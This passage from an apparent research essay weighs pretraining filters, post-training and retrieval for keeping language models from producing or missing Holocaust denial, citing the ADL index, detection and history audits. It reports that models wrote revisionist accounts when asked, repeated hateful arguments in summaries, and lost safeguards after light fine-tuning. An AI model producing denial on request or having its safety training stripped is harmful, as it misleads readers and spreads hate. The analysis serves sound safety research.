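O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model can use information supplied in its input. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each one. They asked for questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a layperson would find hard without it and trivial with it. Filtered models performed well when given the abstract, even though they had been trained on almost nothing about the subject.

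A filtered model's ability to use text it is given is a weakness of filtering for weapons research, but it mostly helps with rebutting Holocaust denial. Suppose a user asks whether Red Cross records show only 271,000 deaths, and the search returns the Arolsen Archives' page. A model that had never encountered the claim could still use the page to explain why a count of death certificates falls short of the death toll. But the test was easier than a real conversation because each abstract contained the answer, whereas a denier's next question may be about something the page doesn't cover.

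The chatbot also has to search for the right thing. If a user quotes the claim in plain words, the chatbot can search for those words, but if a user posts the meme about the pizza shop and the model interprets it as a joke, it probably won't search at all. Retrieval can therefore replace much of the knowledge needed for rebuttal, but it helps less with recognizing coded references, the ability that filtering seems most likely to weaken.

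Chatbots can also pick up false claims from accurate pages. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on the war in Ukraine, which found that chatbots repeated false claims from reputable sources that had mentioned them in order to debunk them. It also cites a finding that models generally prefer accurate summaries of a document but misjudge an inaccurate one if its wording appears in the document. Debunking pages quote deniers word for word, so a developer would need to test for this error on pages about the Holocaust.

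### When a search returns a denial site

A model that can use a museum's page without prior knowledge can also use a denial tract. A user who has just read a tract will tend to search in its vocabulary, and a search engine returns pages that match. There are plenty of fact-checks of the 271,000 claim, but for an obscure claim about the capacity of one crematorium, the best match may be the essay that made the claim.

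The model then has to judge the essay by what it already knows. One trained on thousands of histories has a good chance of noticing that the conclusion is false, whether or not its pretraining data included denial. Exposure to denial might help it recognize the source, since an unfiltered model could have learned that a certain institute publishes denial, while a filtered one would see only footnotes and a respectable name. But a company that runs a chatbot can block the institute's site from its search results. Historians could update that blocklist every week, whereas a pretraining filter is fixed once training begins.

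O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen material, can stop models from using unwanted passages. Models trained this way failed to answer the biology questions even when given the abstract. Circuit breaking would be a poor choice for Holocaust denial, because a model that can't process a denial claim can't refute it.

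They have a better idea in a footnote. A company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. A chatbot for schools could use the same arrangement but restrict the sources instead of the users. Anyone could ask about denial, and the model would consult only pages from museums, archives and trial records.

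### The ADL AI Index

The largest test of how deployed models respond to antisemitism is ADL's index, published on 28 January 2026. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats run between August and October 2025, across 37 sub-categories of anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist content. People and AI models both took part in the scoring. The chats were meant to resemble those of average users, not people trying to break the system.

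The scores below are out of 100 and come from JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*; the model versions come from Gizmodo.

| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49 |
| Llama 4 | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

ADL's announcement gives no separate score for Holocaust denial. It groups denial with older tropes, such as Jewish control of the media, and the models tended to refute this group better than anti-Zionist or extremist material. That fits the expectation that models do best where the historical record is fullest, but it doesn't show how well any of them would explain a particular document.

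In one of the index's tasks, according to JNS, researchers asked models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and give talking points supporting it. Models scored higher if they declined and explained why, and lower if they complied. Gizmodo quotes the general standard as whether a model could "detect and educate against" false theories. A bare refusal would not meet that standard, so the index is one of the few tests that come close to measuring rebuttal.

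A chatbot may still get a good deal of credit for a label alone. Jewish Insider (2026) quotes Claude's typical verdict on the statements it had to analyse, that they "contain antisemitic conspiracy theories and historically inaccurate claims". This verdict is correct, but by itself it offers no evidence. In the study by Rabb and colleagues, a label alone persuaded people far less than a conversation about the facts.

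The models did best on survey questions and worst on summarising documents. Some summaries repeated arguments for hateful theories, such as Jewish control of the financial system, without any counterargument or indication that the theory was harmful. Summarising such a document is very similar to answering from a search that returns a denial site, since in both cases the false argument is already in the model's input. Grok came last overall but largely passed the survey questions, according to Gizmodo. So it could evidently recognise many of these claims when asked about them directly, and its low score reflects how it handled them in other tasks.

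### Disputes over the definitions

ADL's overall ranking depends on what it counts as antisemitism. One of its three content areas is bias against Zionists and Zionism, and people disagree sharply about where criticism of Israel becomes prejudice against Jews. The IHRA definition of antisemitism faces the same dispute. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* explains that critics see the definition's examples as a threat to free speech, especially the one that covers calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavour. Someone who rejects that example could reasonably think that ADL marked a model down for a fair answer.

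ADL's earlier study, *Generating Hate*, also makes the ranking look less stable. It tested four models and described GPT and Claude as particularly biased against Israel. Claude then came first in the 2026 index and received special praise for its answers on anti-Zionist theories. Anthropic may have improved the model, or ADL may have asked different questions. ADL notes that its results capture a moment in time.

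This has little effect on Holocaust denial, because neither side of the argument about Israel has to treat the death toll as an open question. The announcement's general finding on denial is therefore more useful here than the overall scores. *Study Finds Large Language Models Struggle with Detecting and Countering Antisemitic Content*, a web summary of the index, reports a score of 90 for Claude in the anti-Jewish category, ten points above its overall score.

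### How well open models detect antisemitic posts

The index scores a model's whole answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* tests recognition alone by having models answer yes or no for each of 11,315 Twitter posts written between January 2019 and April 2023. Human annotators had judged 17% of the posts antisemitic under the IHRA definition. The eight models, from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama, QwQ and DeepSeek families, ranged from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

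The researchers compared ordinary prompts with a guided prompt that gives the model five steps. The model breaks down the post, checks for sarcasm, coded language, quotation or news reporting, and determines whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. It then compares the post with the IHRA definition and assesses the author's attitude to Jews. Each model answered 30 times per post, and the researchers used the majority answer.

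Llama 3.1 70B did best with the guided prompt, scoring 0.66 on a scale that combines the share of antisemitic posts it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, 0.09 higher than with plainer prompts. The smallest Llama scored 0.13 higher with the guided prompt than with one that only told it to think step by step. On an earlier version of the dataset, the guided Llama 70B scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 of a GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 22,000 examples.

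These gains came without changing the model, so part of what looks like missing knowledge in an ordinary test is knowledge the prompt did not bring out. A developer who finds that a filtered model is poor at recognising denial should try better instructions before concluding that the filter is the cause. But better instructions still leave many mistakes, as the score of 0.66 shows. The models kept mislabelling quotations and news reports, confusing use with mention as pretraining filters do, and some flagged typing errors that resembled slurs.

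The steps that helped most covered sarcasm and criticism, awareness-raising, and the overall attitude of the post's author. Most models did better without the step that told them to check the post against the IHRA definition. Including the full definition with its examples also didn't help Llama 8B or Mistral 24B. When the researchers asked all eight models to define antisemitism, only those two and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama 70B gave answers that didn't refer to IHRA. The researchers suggest that the definition may have appeared less in these models' training data.

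The DeepSeek model complicates that explanation. As its name indicates, DeepSeek made it by further training a Llama model, and the Llama 70B in the same study did refer to IHRA. If the two share most of their pretraining, the later training may have changed which definition the model uses. One answer from each model is weak evidence, but it shows how easily an effect of post-training could be mistaken for a gap in the pretraining data.

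### Audits of answers about atrocities

Three audits have examined historical accuracy instead of prejudice. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) uses the oldest responses, collected from Bing Chat, Google Bard and ChatGPT in September 2023. The researchers asked each chatbot 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, once each in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the 666 responses with answers based on the work of historians.

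No chatbot gave fully accurate responses more than about half the time in any language. Accuracy was higher on general questions about the Holocaust, at about 70% for Bard and ChatGPT in English, but only around 20% for Bing Chat in Russian. The chatbots usually answered correctly about the massacre at Babyn Yar but less often about the 1941 pogrom in Lviv or the massacre in Liubar. More than half of Bard's responses contained invented material, including quotations from witnesses who never existed.

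All three products have since changed greatly, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, though the pattern is more likely to last. These errors seem to come from having too few good documents about an event, and a filter that removed denial would not correct them. A filter that carelessly removed local histories and testimony would make them worse, including the invented witnesses that deniers hope to find.

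In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) put questions about four atrocities to models from the Claude, GPT, Llama, Mixtral and Gemini families, in English and in a language relevant to each atrocity. Specialists based the questions on common denialist claims about the Holocaust, the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine), the Cambodian genocide and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. The answers were generally accurate for the Holocaust, but inconsistent and more open to denialist framing for less documented cases such as Cambodia.

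The researchers suggest training data as an explanation. About 20% of web content is in English and 1.8% in German, compared with 0.12% in Khmer, Cambodia's main language. But they also expect that developers have guarded against distortion of the Holocaust more carefully than of any other atrocity. If so, it's unclear whether the good answers about the Holocaust come from its extensive documentation or from special attention in post-training.

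The study by Ortu and colleagues is the broadest, covering 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one, then had a model write 11 kinds of request about the event, such as for a textbook chapter, a museum label or a social media post. Three other models judged whether each response was closer to the factual account. In a check on 30 responses, their majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86% of the time. No professional historians took part.

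About 15% of the events in the audit came from Germany, which was included mainly for Nazi revisionism. Across the models, 11.4% of responses on German events failed to match the factual account, but a response could fail by being vague, so this figure is not a rate of Holocaust denial. The most common fault in the whole audit was softening or leaving out the worst facts, such as calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Full endorsement of the revisionist account accounted for 0.8% to 4.2% of the failures, depending on the model.

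Accuracy also depended on the requested format. Fact-checks and textbook chapters were the most accurate, and social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches were the least. A model could produce what IHRA calls distortion when writing a tactful caption.

### When the user asks for the deniers' version

Ortu and colleagues then changed the requests to ask explicitly for the revisionist account. The table shows the percentage of responses that the judges did not place closer to the factual account.

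| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

These models are small or medium-sized, and the results cover all 500 events rather than only the Holocaust, which developers may guard more closely. Still, each row compares a model with itself, on the same pretraining data, so the jump from about 14% to 95% for Qwen3-32B must come from the request. The model had learned enough to give the factual account most of the time, but it wrote a non-factual one when told to.

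Whether a model objects to Holocaust denial seems to depend mainly on post-training. A model that has learned accurate history won't necessarily object, even if denial text was kept in its pretraining data. Filtering out that text may not prevent the model from producing denial either, because a user can supply the false account in a request and ask the model to write it up.

*Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), an older test, found the same behavior under harsher conditions. It pushed a range of models into producing toxic text and collected 10,484 outputs that mentioned the Holocaust. A classifier based on Mistral labeled 94.9% of them as misrepresenting it, by denying it or blaming it on Jews. These outputs came from exchanges that were already toxic, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models denied the Holocaust in general. Every model had refused at least one request, which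 means that they had safety training but it didn't reliably prevent toxic text.

Some products deliberately omit such restraint. In June 2026, Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026) reported on an "alternative" chatbot that conservative influencers in the United States were using to spread disinformation. Euronews journalists tested the chatbot, and the Hungarian edition of the story lists Holocaust denial and racist conspiracy theories first among their findings. One can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether its makers trained a model on denial, removed the safety training from someone else's model, or just wrote an instruction to reject mainstream accounts. The results in the table make the last explanation plausible.

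### What differences between chatbots can show

Claude and Grok finished 59 points apart in the ADL index, although their developers probably trained both on much the same public web. The evidence points toward post-training and instructions as the explanation for the gap, but this comparison between companies is the weakest part of that evidence.

No outsider knows what either company removed from its pretraining data. A company that takes antisemitism seriously may well filter more carefully and also put more work into post-training, in which case the two would be correlated across products. Models also differ in size, the languages they have learned and whether they can search the web. A ranking of finished chatbots combines the effects of all these differences, so it can't show whether a filter helped or harmed any of them.

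The ranking also changes with the test. Grok-3-mini was the most accurate of the five models that Ortu and colleagues tested with neutral requests, while Grok ranked last of six in the ADL's test. The two tests probably used different versions of Grok, and Ortu and colleagues' test covered world history while the ADL's covered antisemitism and extremism. But a model can know history well and still score poorly on the ADL's test.

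Comparisons that hold the model's pretraining constant, or nearly so, are more informative. A guided prompt improved detection without any change to the models' weights. The same models did better on ADL's survey questions than on its document summaries. Bing Chat and ChatGPT were both built on versions of GPT, yet ChatGPT added moral commentary to more than half of its English and Russian answers about atrocities in Ukraine, while Bing Chat added it to between a fifth and a quarter. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that what happens after pretraining has a large effect on how a chatbot handles denial.

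These findings don't show that pretraining is unimportant. All of these models were presumably trained on a lot of Holocaust history and at least some denial, and instructions can only help a model use what it has learned or what is in its input.

### Models whose weights anyone can change

The points above apply only when a company controls its chatbot. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it without the search engine, the blocklist or the instructions, and can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer, have consistently undone the safeguards that developers add in post-training. A developer who discovers this can't recall the copies. The only protection that stays with the model is its lack of knowledge about whatever it didn't learn in pretraining.

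The strongest practical reason to filter is that even harmless fine-tuning can undo safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a business might adapt a model to its own documents. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, and the model regained its dangerous biology knowledge. The models pretrained on filtered data still lacked that knowledge. By analogy, a museum or school that adapted an open model might accidentally remove its training against denial, and would be better off if the model had seen few denial tracts in pretraining.

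The argument for filtering is much weaker when it comes to people who set out to produce denial. O'Brien and colleagues concede that where a model could find harmful material with a search tool, a person could usually find it without the model. That is certainly true of denial tracts, so removing them from training data withholds very little from a committed denier. The model might imitate denial less fluently, but if it writes well, one tract in its input could probably make up the difference.

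The effect of filtering may also not last if siding with deniers is a tendency rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful text in general, and found that variants of these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

Filtering also does more harm to open models. A company's chatbot can look up the death certificates, but a model running on a laptop without an internet connection has only its weights. If the filter removed the pages debunking denial along with the denial tracts, nothing later in the system will replace them.
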